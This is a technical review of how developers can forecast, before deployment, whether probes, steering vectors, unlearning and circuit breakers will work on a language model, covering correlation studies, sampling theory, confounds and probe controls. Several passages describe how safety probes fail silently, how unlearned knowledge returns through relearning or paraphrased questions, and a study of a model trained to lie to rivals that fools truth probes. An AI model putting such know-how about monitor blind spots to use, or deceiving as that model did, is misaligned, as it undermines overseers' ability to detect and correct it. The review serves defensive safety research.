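# Predicting before deployment whether a safety intervention will work on a given model

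## Four safety interventions and how their success can be forecast

Developers apply safety interventions to a trained language model to reduce the harm it can do. Four kinds act on the model's internal computations: probes, which detect signs of trouble; steering vectors, which shift behaviour; unlearning procedures, which suppress dangerous or private knowledge; and circuit breakers, which interrupt harmful output. Each works well on some models and concepts and badly on others. Since 2025, researchers have looked for predictors, which are measurements that take little compute and help a developer forecast, before deployment, how well an intervention will work on a given model and concept.

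A simple example is the steering vector, a list of numbers that a developer adds to the model's internal state while it runs to make some concept more prominent in the output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the same method to build vectors for two dozen simple concepts. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the vector for continents raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77, while vectors for parity (odd against even numbers) typically raised theirs by less than 0.01. The effect also depends on the layer where the vector is added. Billa steered prompts about London toward Paris on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Steering worked at layer 22 of 26, where the model located Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", but had no effect at layer 13, the middle of the model and the usual choice.

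A recipe can also fail when a developer carries it from one model to another. In the LessWrong post *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, an independent researcher estimated a direction for refusal in Llama-3 and another in Gemma-2. Both directions detected refusals well. Deleting the direction from Llama-3's internal state lowered the refusal rate, as one would expect if the model relies on it, but deleting it from Gemma-2's raised the rate by three percentage points. A developer who had checked only detection would have missed the problem on Gemma-2. This was a silent failure, meaning that the intervention did not work even though the usual check gave good results. To predict it, the developer would have needed a measurement that could tell the two models apart in advance, and some idea of how far to trust that measurement.

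### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and from those of earlier tokens, and adds the result back:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's activation at layer $\ell$, and the running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it picks the next token from those scores. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each activation, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers. Because activations have the same length at every layer, a researcher can read one at any layer, add a vector to it,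 or apply the unembedding early to see which token would score highest if the model stopped there.

Many properties of text seem to correspond to directions in this space, and the interventions make use of these directions. A researcher can estimate a property's direction by averaging the activations on examples that have the property and subtracting the average on examples that lack it, which gives the difference-of-means direction. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews evidence for such directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and other properties, but judges the claim that all or nearly all properties work this way "almost certainly false". Researchers therefore have to test whether a usable direction exists for a given concept, model and layer, and much of the work on forecasting is an attempt to find this out early.

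### What each intervention does, and what counts as working

A **probe** is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The common linear form computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and flags the input if the sum passes a threshold. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the activation at the prompt's last token, using up to 1,000 labelled prompts per task, for tasks such as detecting harmful requests and personal information. A probe doesn't change the model's behaviour and takes very little compute to run. It works if it catches most of the bad cases at a false-positive rate the operator can tolerate. That rate has to be low, because on a service with a million harmless prompts a day, a rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms. Duan therefore measured recall, the share of true cases caught, at false-positive rates of 1%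 and 5%.

A **steering vector** changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. At a chosen layer, the developer replaces each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the vector (often a difference-of-means direction) and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as successful if the response shows the target concept and still answers the prompt coherently. Attempts fail when the strength is too low for the concept to appear, or so high that the text becomes incoherent, for instance an endless row of emojis. The success rate therefore rises and then falls as strength increases, and the useful range differs considerably between concepts. Across three small models and all the strengths tried, only 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded.

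Other studies measure steering differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Billa measures the change in probability of a single next token, which is a clean measurement but doesn't show whether a long answer stays coherent. Braun also measures reliability across prompts, because a vector with a good average effect can still shift the model's behavior in the wrong direction on some prompts.

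**Unlearning** aims to remove the influence of a chosen set of data, the forget set, while keeping the model useful on unrelated tasks (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, *OpenUnlearning*, 2025). A second set, the retain set, helps preserve the model's other knowledge and abilities. Asking the model about the forgotten material is not a sufficient test, because a model can hold a fact in its weights without producing it. Dorna and colleagues cite work in which paraphrasing the questions raised evaluation scores on "unlearned" models tenfold. Researchers therefore add a stress test called relearning, in which they train the model briefly on related or forgotten material. If the unlearning worked, the model regains the knowledge no faster than a model that never had it. This standard is hard to meet. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of relearning restored about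 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions in a Llama-3.1-8B treated with RMU, a popular unlearning method.

A **circuit breaker** is meant to stop harmful output directly, whatever prompt led to it. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a model so that the activations behind harmful answers turn away from their original direction while those behind harmless answers stay where they were. An attacker may still get past the model's refusal, but the harmful answer then breaks off or becomes incoherent. The method succeeds if it blocks harmful output under attacks the developer did not train against, with little loss of ability. Averaged over ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% on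 Mistral-7B-Instruct. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, barely changed (8.05 to 8.00, and 7.60 to 7.53). These results are strong, but they cover only two language models, and a developer with a different model has to guess whether they carry over.

A developer with labelled data can directly observe before release whether a probe or steering vector works. Unlearning and circuit breakers have to withstand later attacks, so developers can only use tests before release to forecast whether they will.

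### Three moments for a forecast

Billa's predictor can be used at the earliest stage, before the intervention exists, when the developer has only the unmodified model. It applies the unembedding to activations at each layer and counts how often the correct answer already ranks first, which requires no training or steering. The developer can use it to decide whether to build a steering vector and for which layer. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) covers the same stage but predicts steering's side effects. The candidates for steering are features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into many separate components, and the predictors are low-compute statistics of those features.

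Developers can also make a forecast after building the intervention, to decide whether to release the model or which of several candidate versions to release. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched 398 public models that had already undergone unlearning for traces of the removed knowledge. They asked questions that alluded to a forgotten person without naming them, and checked whether the name appeared among the ten highest-ranked tokens decoded from the middle-to-late layers. When they put a subset of the models through relearning, these traces predicted how fast and how fully a model would recover overall, but not which facts would come back.

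The last occasion for a forecast comes months later, when an updated model is about to replace the old one and the intervention has not changed. Duan studies this case for probes. A company may fine-tune its model, or quantize it (store the weights at lower precision to save money), while the probe keeps the weights it learned on the original. Before testing the new version, the developer knows the type of update, how well the probe worked on the original model, and how that model's activations were laid out. Duan asks whether this is enough to predict which probes will degrade, so that someone can recheck those first.

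Published studies differ in which of these moments they address, and a good result at one is weak evidence about the others because the available information and the possible failures differ. For example, a concept may have a clear direction in the untouched model, but a probe for it may stop working after fine-tuning moves that direction. For steering, the two earlier moments differ little. Braun's predictors use the vector and the activations that went into it, but computing a difference of means takes so little compute that a developer loses almost nothing by building the vector before forecasting. Unlearning and circuit breakers each require a training run, so a forecast from the untouched model would save substantial money.

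### How to score a predictor

Most studies report a Spearman correlation, written $\rho$. The researcher ranks the cases (concepts, say) by the predictor, ranks them again by how well the intervention turned out, and compares the two orders. With no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of case $i$ and $n$ is the number of cases. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and reversed orders give −1. In a list of five, swapping two neighbours brings $\rho$ down to 0.9. Billa reports $\rho$ between 0.86 and 0.91 on each of five models, over 24 concept families.

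Concepts for which the predictor and the steering effect are both zero can inflate these correlations, because they are easy to rank last. When Billa dropped the concepts with a predictor value of 0.1 or less, $\rho$ fell to about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it stayed at 0.84 or above on three other models. The correlation also depends on which cases are compared. Billa's first comparison, across five families with different question formats and numbers of possible answers, gave a non-significant 0.18, and the strong correlation appeared only with families built to a common template. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. The correlation between internal change and relearning in *TRIAGE* is 0.65 over 11 versions of one model. The standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be very weak or very strong.

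For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers use the AUROC instead of a rank correlation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers in this field use it in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some use it to evaluate the intervention itself, as when Duan measures how well a probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Others use it to evaluate a measurement made on whole models. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models that had seen the forget set's facts and 30 that had not, then tested how well various unlearning metrics told them apart. ROUGE, a widely used measure of text overlap, had an AUROC of 0.79, which means it would put about one in five pairs in the wrong order.

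A deployed system runs at one threshold, called the operating point, so its operator needs to know the false-positive and true-positive rates there. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it can stay the same when a shift in scores makes the threshold in use perform badly. Error rates at the operating point also matter for a predictor that gives a go or no-go verdict, because putting a broken safeguard into service after a false all-clear is worse than losing an afternoon of testing to a false warning.

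Finally, researchers should test a predictor on cases that played no part in its design. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether steering would fall short, succeed or overshoot, and kept 30 of their 150 concepts out of its training. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each outcome and averages the three results. For difference-of-means steering, the score was about 0.80 on the training concepts and 0.72 on the held-out ones, a moderate drop. Without held-out cases, one can't tell whether a predictor has captured a general rule or only fits the data used to build it. The LessWrong post uses a cutoff of 0.80 to choose between two ways of estimating a direction, and the choice is right in all 22 cases. But the researcher set the cutoff after seeing those cases, and is least confident in the claim that it transfers to other features.

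It also helps to compare a predictor with a simple rule. Duan's comparison includes lookup tables, such as the average past damage for each combination of update and probe type. The best of these reached correlations of about 0.58 to 0.64, depending on what Duan held out, which makes a learned predictor's $\rho = 0.67$ less impressive.

### Concepts and models as the sample

Suppose a study tests a predictor on forty concepts in a single model and finds an excellent correlation. All forty data points share the same weights, training data and vocabulary, so any quirk of that model affects every one of them. The result may be a sound guide to other concepts in that model, but for judging whether the predictor works on a new model, the study has a sample size of one, however many concepts it tests.

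Braun's study tested 36 behaviours on one model, Llama 2-7B-Chat. *Steering off Course* (da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) instead tested existing steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method, function vectors, compresses worked examples of a task into a vector meant to replace them. With default settings, only 20% of model-task combinations reached 90% of the performance that five real examples give. An extensive search over settings raised that share to 52%. Another method, DoLa, compares predictions from different layers to make answers more factual. It raised Llama 1 7B's score on one measure of truthfulness from 26% to 32%, left Llama 2 7B's at 29%, and lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern linking the differences between models to depth, number of attention heads, vocabulary size or other design features.

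Duan's benchmark has 2,520 measurements, but they come from only two models, combined with different probes, updates, layers and random seeds. When Duan trained the predictor on one model and tested it on the other, it beat the best lookup table by 0.026, less than the 0.05 margin set in advance. It met that margin for unseen updates, update families and probe types. In the sparse-autoencoder study, side effects were predictable on all four models, but the statistics that predicted them varied from model to model.

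In Billa's results, scores computed on Gemma-2-2B predicted which concepts would steer well on Llama-3.1-8B ($\rho = 0.88$), so the order of concepts from easy to hard seems to be partly shared between models. This helps a developer choose among concepts, but not predict how strongly a new model will respond to steering overall, because the ranking only compares concepts within a model.

### What a forecast costs

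Geometric measurements, which only read activations, take the least compute. Billa's measurement takes one pass through the model for each prompt, plus about 10% more compute to apply the unembedding at every layer. Trying a steering vector at every layer of a 32-layer model takes about thirty times as much. The steerability analysis took around two hours per model on a single consumer graphics card.

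In a short trial, researchers apply the intervention briefly and observe the effect. Fan and colleagues generate up to six tokens at each candidate strength, compare the steered activations with unsteered ones on the same text, and generate full answers only for the most promising strengths. With up to 20 full answers per prompt, this method found a working strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search, while generating about 11% as many tokens. It used about 40% as many tokens as a search that stops at its first success. These figures exclude the work of building the predictor, which required 1.4 million steered answers labeled by another language model.

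A full evaluation measures the outcome itself. For steering, the model generates complete answers and a judge grades them. For unlearning, evaluators do a relearning run on both the unlearned model and a comparison model that never saw the forgotten data. A circuit breaker must be tested against many attacks, some of which use optimisation to search for a new adversarial prompt. Repeating these tests for every layer, concept and update would be laborious, so even an imperfect predictor is useful for deciding what to test first. Duan recommends using such a predictor for "triage, not certification", followed by the full measurement.

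## Theory: what activations can and cannot reveal in advance

### Steering as a first-order effect

When a developer adds a vector $d$ to an activation at layer $\ell$, every later layer processes the altered activation. If those layers are nearly linear around the original activation, calculus gives a forecast of the result. Let $J_\ell$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the last layer's activation with respect to the activation at layer $\ell$. The last activation then moves by about $J_\ell d$, and the score $z_t$ of token $t$ changes by

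$$\Delta z_t \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\,u_t^\top J_\ell\, d = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,g_t^\top d, \qquad g_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding, with the fixed parts of the model's final normalisation folded in, and $\sigma$, which the derivation holds constant, is the number by which that normalisation divides the activation. Steering works when $g_t^\top d$ is large for the target token and smaller for its competitors. If $d$ is perpendicular to $g_t$, it has no first-order effect on the target, no matter how clearly $d$ separates examples of the concept.

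Billa uses a simpler version that skips the later layers altogether. The residual stream carries part of $d$ to the end unchanged, so one can treat $J_\ell$ as the identity. With $C$ for the final normalisation followed by the unembedding, this gives

$$C(h+d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

A developer can therefore decode the steering vector as if it were an activation and check whether the target ranks high. The sum can't be exact, because normalisation removes length, so $C(d)$ is the same for $d$ and $2d$. With the common RMS normalisation, the exact result is an average of $C(h)$ and $C(d)$, weighted by the lengths of $h$ and $d$ and then rescaled. This means the decoded vector gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

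The target's score in $C(d)$ correlated with the measured steering effect on three models, at $\rho$ between 0.73 and 0.84. It also explains a case that Billa's main predictor missed. One parity family looked moderately promising because the right answer already ranked first on 27% of prompts at the best layer, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003. This is because "odd" ranked only 13,440th in the vocabulary when the vector was decoded. A gender family is harder to explain. Its vector did point at "she", but the gain was only 0.012. Billa attributes this to a baseline probability that was already about 0.4, though that seems to leave plenty of room for a larger gain.

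Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, include the later layers in the calculation. They average $J_\ell$ over many texts and positions and steer along the resulting $g_t$. They tested 300 words on each of 19 language models, steering at about half depth. In 18 of the models, steering made 92% to 100% of the words the top candidate. In the other, Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52% at half depth and 98.7% at a later layer. The formula also predicts side effects, since $g_t^\top d$ can be computed for every other word. These predictions had a mean rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured changes, compared with at most 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words.

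These results and Billa's finding that steering at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B did nothing are probably both right, though they seem to conflict. Billa added a difference of means, while Murphy and Brostow added the direction that the later layers turn into the target word. Middle layers can be steerable even when the difference of means is the wrong vector to add. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also used different models and steering strengths.

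The range over which the linear approximation holds has to be measured. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares single layers with their Jacobians and finds an error of about 5% for perturbations below a tenth of a reference vector's size. Steering vectors can be much larger. Murphy and Brostow's were as long as a typical activation, so the 0.70 is better than one might expect. The Jacobian also varies from prompt to prompt. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), the main directions of Jacobians from different prompts aligned at about 0.8 in early and late layers and less well in the middle. Averaging the Jacobian gives the right average effect to first order, but a vector can still fail on prompts whose Jacobian is unusual.

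The formula implies that only $J_\ell d$ affects the output, so adding to $d$ any vector that $J_\ell$ maps to zero changes the steering vector but not the behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this in practice for five traits on two models. A steering vector that works is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction for the concept.

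### How many examples a direction needs

The first-order argument takes $d$ as given, but a developer has to estimate it from examples. Let $\mu$ be the true difference between the two class means, and let $T$ be the total within-class variance, which sums the variance of every coordinate in both classes. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use their ratio as a predictor of steerability:

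$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{T}$$

With $n$ independent examples per class, the estimated difference is $\mu + e$, where the error $e$ has an expected squared length of $T/n$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, $e$ is usually almost perpendicular to $\mu$. The true difference and the error then form the two short sides of a right triangle, with the estimate as the long side, so

$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + T/n} = \frac{nS}{nS+1}$$

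where $\theta$ is the angle between the estimate and the truth. With 150 examples per class and $S = 0.01$, $nS$ is 1.5, the squared cosine is 0.6 and the cosine is 0.77. That is an error of 39 degrees. With $S = 0.1$ the cosine is 0.97.

| $S$ | Cosine with the true difference, $n = 150$ | Examples per class for a cosine of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.36 | about 9,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | about 930 |
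| 0.1 | 0.97 | about 93 |
| 1 | 0.997 | about 10 |

This gives one plausible reason why $S$ would predict steering. When $S$ is low, the developer is adding mostly noise. It also suggests using more data, which shrinks the noise. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the same rate for a related set-up in which one class is fixed and the other is a random sample. In that set-up, the total variance of the estimated direction is inversely proportional to the sample size.

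A developer doesn't know $\mu$, but can split the data in half, estimate the direction from each half, and compute the cosine between the two estimates. By the same reasoning, it should be about $nS/(nS+2)$. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derives this in different notation and checks it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. The cosine ranged from 0.979 to 0.994, depending on the layer, and the formula was never off by more than 0.0008. Unequal variance across dimensions hardly matters, because the formula depends only on the total variance.

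Varshney's measurements imply an $S$ of roughly 0.35 to 1.2, so sampling noise is a minor problem for that contrast. Braun's steering datasets needed more examples. For most of them, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a reference vector built from 500. If the reference were exact, this would imply an $S$ of about 0.06 or more. Braun's examples come in matched pairs, which reduces sampling noise because variation shared by both members of a pair cancels in the difference.

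$S$ computed from a sample is too high because the squared length of the estimated difference includes noise, which adds about $1/n$ to the ratio. With 150 examples per class, a true $S$ of 0.01 would measure as about 0.017, and a concept with no signal would score about 0.007. Values of $S$ from small datasets therefore need a correction before they are compared.

### Confounds

More data removes sampling noise but not confounds. Suppose the positive examples are also longer than the negative ones, and length shifts the mean activation by a vector $c$. As $n$ grows, the estimate converges on $\mu + c$. If $c$ is as long as $\mu$ and perpendicular to it, the estimate's cosine with the direction the developer wants converges on 0.71, however many examples the developer collects. Yet both checks improve, because $S$ doubles if the within-class variance is unchanged, and the two halves of the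 data agree better than they would without the confound. Varshney's harmful and harmless prompts come from two separate public datasets, so some of the large separation between them may reflect differences in style.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, deliberately built an extreme case using a simple game in which a model is given a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the game prescribes, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either. Jayabahu trained such probes on a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to lie to rivals every time. On rival trials, their AUROC for the truth was 0.006, meaning they ranked the true bit almost perfectly backwards, as one would expect if they detected the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both kinds of trial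 scored 1.000 on the same activations.

That comparison isn't quite fair, since the mixed probes had about twice as many training examples. But more ally trials could not have shown which label the first probe was tracking, because the two labels never differ on those trials. Validating on ally trials didn't help either. In a second experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both classified held-out ally trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. To tell which label a probe is tracking, a developer needs examples where the two labels differ.

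### The best direction for detection

Even with unlimited clean data, the mean difference is usually not the best direction for a probe. Write the probe's weights as a vector $w$. One natural aim is to push the two classes' average scores apart relative to the spread within each class:

$$R(w) = \frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\, w}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the sum of the two within-class covariance matrices. Setting the derivative to zero gives

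$$(w^\top\Sigma w)\,\mu = (w^\top\mu)\,\Sigma w$$

The two quantities in brackets are scalars, so $\Sigma w$ must point along $\mu$. The solution is Fisher's direction, $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which also maximises AUROC for Gaussian classes. Fisher's direction matches the mean difference only when $\mu$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, for example when the noise has equal variance in all directions.

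The choice of direction can greatly affect how well two classes separate. In a two-dimensional example, the class means differ by 2 along each axis, and each class has variance 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The mean-difference direction weights both axes equally and reaches an AUROC of 0.81. Fisher's direction gives the noisier first axis a ninth of the second axis's weight and reaches 0.93.

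$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. In 4,096 dimensions it has more than eight million separate entries, and an estimate from 150 examples per class can't be inverted. The usual fix is to add a constant to the diagonal, but the larger the constant, the closer the resulting direction is to the mean difference. Fisher's direction is also not necessarily better for steering. It minimises the noise in a readout, whereas a steering vector has to produce a change that the later layers turn into the target behaviour.

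Murphy and Brostow point out that one can apply any invertible change of coordinates at a layer and undo it in the next layer's weights without changing the network's function. Such a change preserves the product $g_t^\top d$ and the best achievable Fisher's ratio $R$, but it generally changes angles and $S$. For example, if two coordinates have variance 1 in each class and the class means differ by 1 along the first, $S$ is 0.25. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold raises $S$ to 0.50, though the model still computes the same function. All concepts within one layer of one model share the same coordinates, so this matters mostly for comparisons between layers or models.

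An estimated direction can separate two classes almost perfectly and still be inaccurate. In 4,096 dimensions with equal noise in every direction, $S = 0.01$ means the class centres are about nine standard deviations apart. A direction estimated from 150 examples per class is then 39 degrees from the true one, yet it separates new examples with an AUROC above 0.999. The noise in real activations is much less even, so the exact numbers will differ, but AUROC can't rank directions once they all score near 1.

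### Separability in high dimensions

Performance on the training examples is even less informative. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling $p$ points in $N$ dimensions a flat boundary can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation for boundaries through the origin. Assume that the points are in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Now add one point. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one labelling of the new set. It extends to two if some separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a slight shift then puts that point on either side. Forcing a boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so

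$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1)$$

which leads to

$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{k}$$

When $p$ is at most $N$, the sum covers every binomial coefficient and the count is $2^p$, so every possible labelling is separable. A researcher with 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions can assign the labels by tossing a coin and still find a linear probe that fits all of them. The share of separable labellings falls to one half at $p = 2N$, or 8,192 points here, with nearly all labellings separable at 7,500 points and almost none at 9,000. Real activations often lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions, which makes arbitrary labellings harder to fit, but a developer with a few hundred examples can usually still fit most of them.

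Testing on held-out examples fixes this particular problem. As a control, *To See or To Please* (2026) assigned random labels to 1,000 hidden states from each of three vision-language models and trained a probe at every layer. Held-out accuracy averaged about 0.48 and never passed 0.53. The same kind of probe reached at least 0.99 when detecting whether the model had received the real image.

A held-out test can still mislead if it repeats items that the probe could memorise in training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses this for probes that label parts of speech. Its control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on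 the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored about the same on parts of speech (97.3%) but much higher on the control (92.8%). On the second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4), so the first layer's higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise.

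*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that the best model for this control is "a pure memorizer", which makes it a poor match for any real language task. Researchers still use the idea, adapting the control to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Earlier states recover it more often, so a probe could score well just by telling early states from late ones. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position, and the real probes beat it by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For a safety probe, the obvious shortcut is the prompt template or topic, and a developer could control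 for the template by giving each one a random label.

### Information the model does not use

If a probe was trained on clean data and has high held-out accuracy and low control accuracy, the activations contain the property, but the model may not use it. For example, if an activation has two coordinates and the later layers use only the first, a probe can decode whatever is in the second, even though changing the second coordinate has no effect on the output.

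In Billa's experiments, a trained linear probe classified concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Billa therefore trains a small neural network to correct an activation so that the unembedding gives the right answer, and uses it to distinguish three cases. If the network fails, Billa takes the concept to be absent from that layer and expects no steering method to work. If the network succeeds but the unembedding alone fails, the concept is present in a form that difference-of-means steering can't use. If the unembedding gives the right answer without the network, steering should work.

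For sequences such as days of the week, the network recovered 91% of answers at layer 5, while the plain unembedding recovered none before layer 18. The middle category fits the data well. The claim about absent concepts is less certain, because a small network can miss information that a better one would find, and a vector can make a model output a word that its current activation doesn't contain.

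*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives a starker example from Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. A probe distinguished two kinds of task with 1.000 accuracy at all 32 layers, largely because the tasks use different vocabulary. But interventions had their main effect around layer 5, which the probe's accuracy could not have predicted because it was the same at every layer.

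Finding out whether a model uses a probe's direction takes an intervention, such as deleting the direction and observing what changes, because the probe's weights are an unreliable guide. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truth probe into sparse-autoencoder features and removed some of them from the model. The features best aligned with the probe's weights were often not the ones that drove behaviour. Removing features chosen for both their alignment and how active they were flipped the model's answers 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the best-aligned features.

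### A theorem on activation-only metrics

A theorem from September 2026 makes a more general claim about what activations can't reveal. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, want to predict how well an image classifier will do on new kinds of data. They describe a network by its circuits, the sparse subgraphs that carry out its prediction for each class. A network is circuit-robust if each class keeps a similar circuit when the data change and different classes keep distinct ones. The theorem concerns any metric of the form

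$$M(C_1, C_2) = \tilde M\big(\phi(C_1), \phi(C_2)\big)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are sets of circuits and $\phi$ keeps only the activations they produce on the source data, the data available before deployment. For every such metric, there is a robust and a non-robust set of circuits with the same score.

The proof compares two sets of circuits with a reference set. The first is an exact copy of the reference, so it is trivially robust. The second routes the computation through a parallel group of neurons but produces the same activations on all source data. The metric receives identical inputs for both, so it must score them equally. But the rerouted circuits form a different graph, whose similarity to the reference graph can be arbitrarily low.

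In this proof, "non-robust" means only that the circuit has changed. The proof doesn't show that accuracy drops, and a rerouted network might still work well on new data. The proof also defines $\phi$ by the activations of the next-to-last layer, so it leaves open whether a metric computed from earlier layers would detect the rerouting.

A simpler example closes both gaps. Let $x_1$ stand for harmful intent in a prompt and $x_2$ for alarming vocabulary, and suppose the two always occur together in the source data. One network computes its output from $x_1$ and another from $x_2$. Their activations agree at every layer on the source data, so any score based on those activations, including $S$, probe accuracy and the cosine between directions, is the same for both. After release, users make harmful requests in bland language, and only the first network still works. This is the same confound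 problem as before, but inside the model instead of the probe.

The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but not how common they are among networks that people train in practice. Banerjee and colleagues trained 48 image classifiers on three of the four visual styles in PACS, a benchmark with seven object classes, and tested them on the fourth. Three standard measures of similarity between activations (CKA, SVCCA and RSA) had rank correlations of 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14 with accuracy on the unseen style. Their own score, which compares circuits across the training styles, had a correlation of 0.88.

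These results are a poor test of the theorem because the researchers computed the three standard measures on numerical summaries of circuits instead of raw activations. The result for plain accuracy on held-out source data is more informative. As a predictor, this baseline scored 0.73, ranking real classifiers fairly well even though it can't distinguish two networks that behave identically on the source data. A measure with this limitation can therefore still be useful on average, but that is less reassuring for a safeguard that has to work in rare cases. None of the 48 networks was a language model, and the researchers checked the assumed link between circuit similarity and accuracy on benchmarks but did not prove it.

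The theorem doesn't cover measurements that use more than source activations. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the derivative of the output with respect to $x_1$ is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second, so the Jacobian distinguishes them without any new data. Changing one input while holding the other fixed would also distinguish them. The derivative doesn't show which network is safe. To determine that, the developer has to know that intent matters and vocabulary doesn't, or find prompts in which the two differ.

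## Correlation studies: separability, direction quality and steering

Theory does not establish how often a high separation score coincides with successful steering. Since 2025, several groups have ranked dozens of concepts by each measure and compared the rankings. Most used difference-of-means steering and scored it on questions with two possible answers.

### Three measures of separation

Suppose a developer has $n$ pairs of activations from one layer. In each pair, $a_i^+$ comes from an answer that shows the behaviour and $a_i^-$ from one that doesn't. The steering vector $v$ is the mean of the differences $\Delta_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-$.

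The discriminability index $d'$ measures how far apart the two classes lie along $v$. With $m$ for the midpoint between the class means, each activation $a$ has a position

$$\kappa(a) = \frac{2\,(a-m)^\top v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

This scale puts the average positive example at 1 and the average negative one at −1. The index divides the gap between the averages by the spread within the classes:

$$d' = \frac{|\operatorname{mean}(\kappa^+) - \operatorname{mean}(\kappa^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{var}(\kappa^+)+\operatorname{var}(\kappa^-)\right)}}$$

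For normally distributed classes with equal spread, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, a $d'$ of 2 to 0.92, and a $d'$ of 4 to 0.998. Above a $d'$ of 4, AUROC barely changes, while $d'$ keeps growing as the classes move further apart.

Directional agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector:

$$\bar c = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\Delta_i^\top v}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

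The signal-to-noise ratio is the $S$ of the previous section, the squared length of $v$ divided by the total within-class variance.

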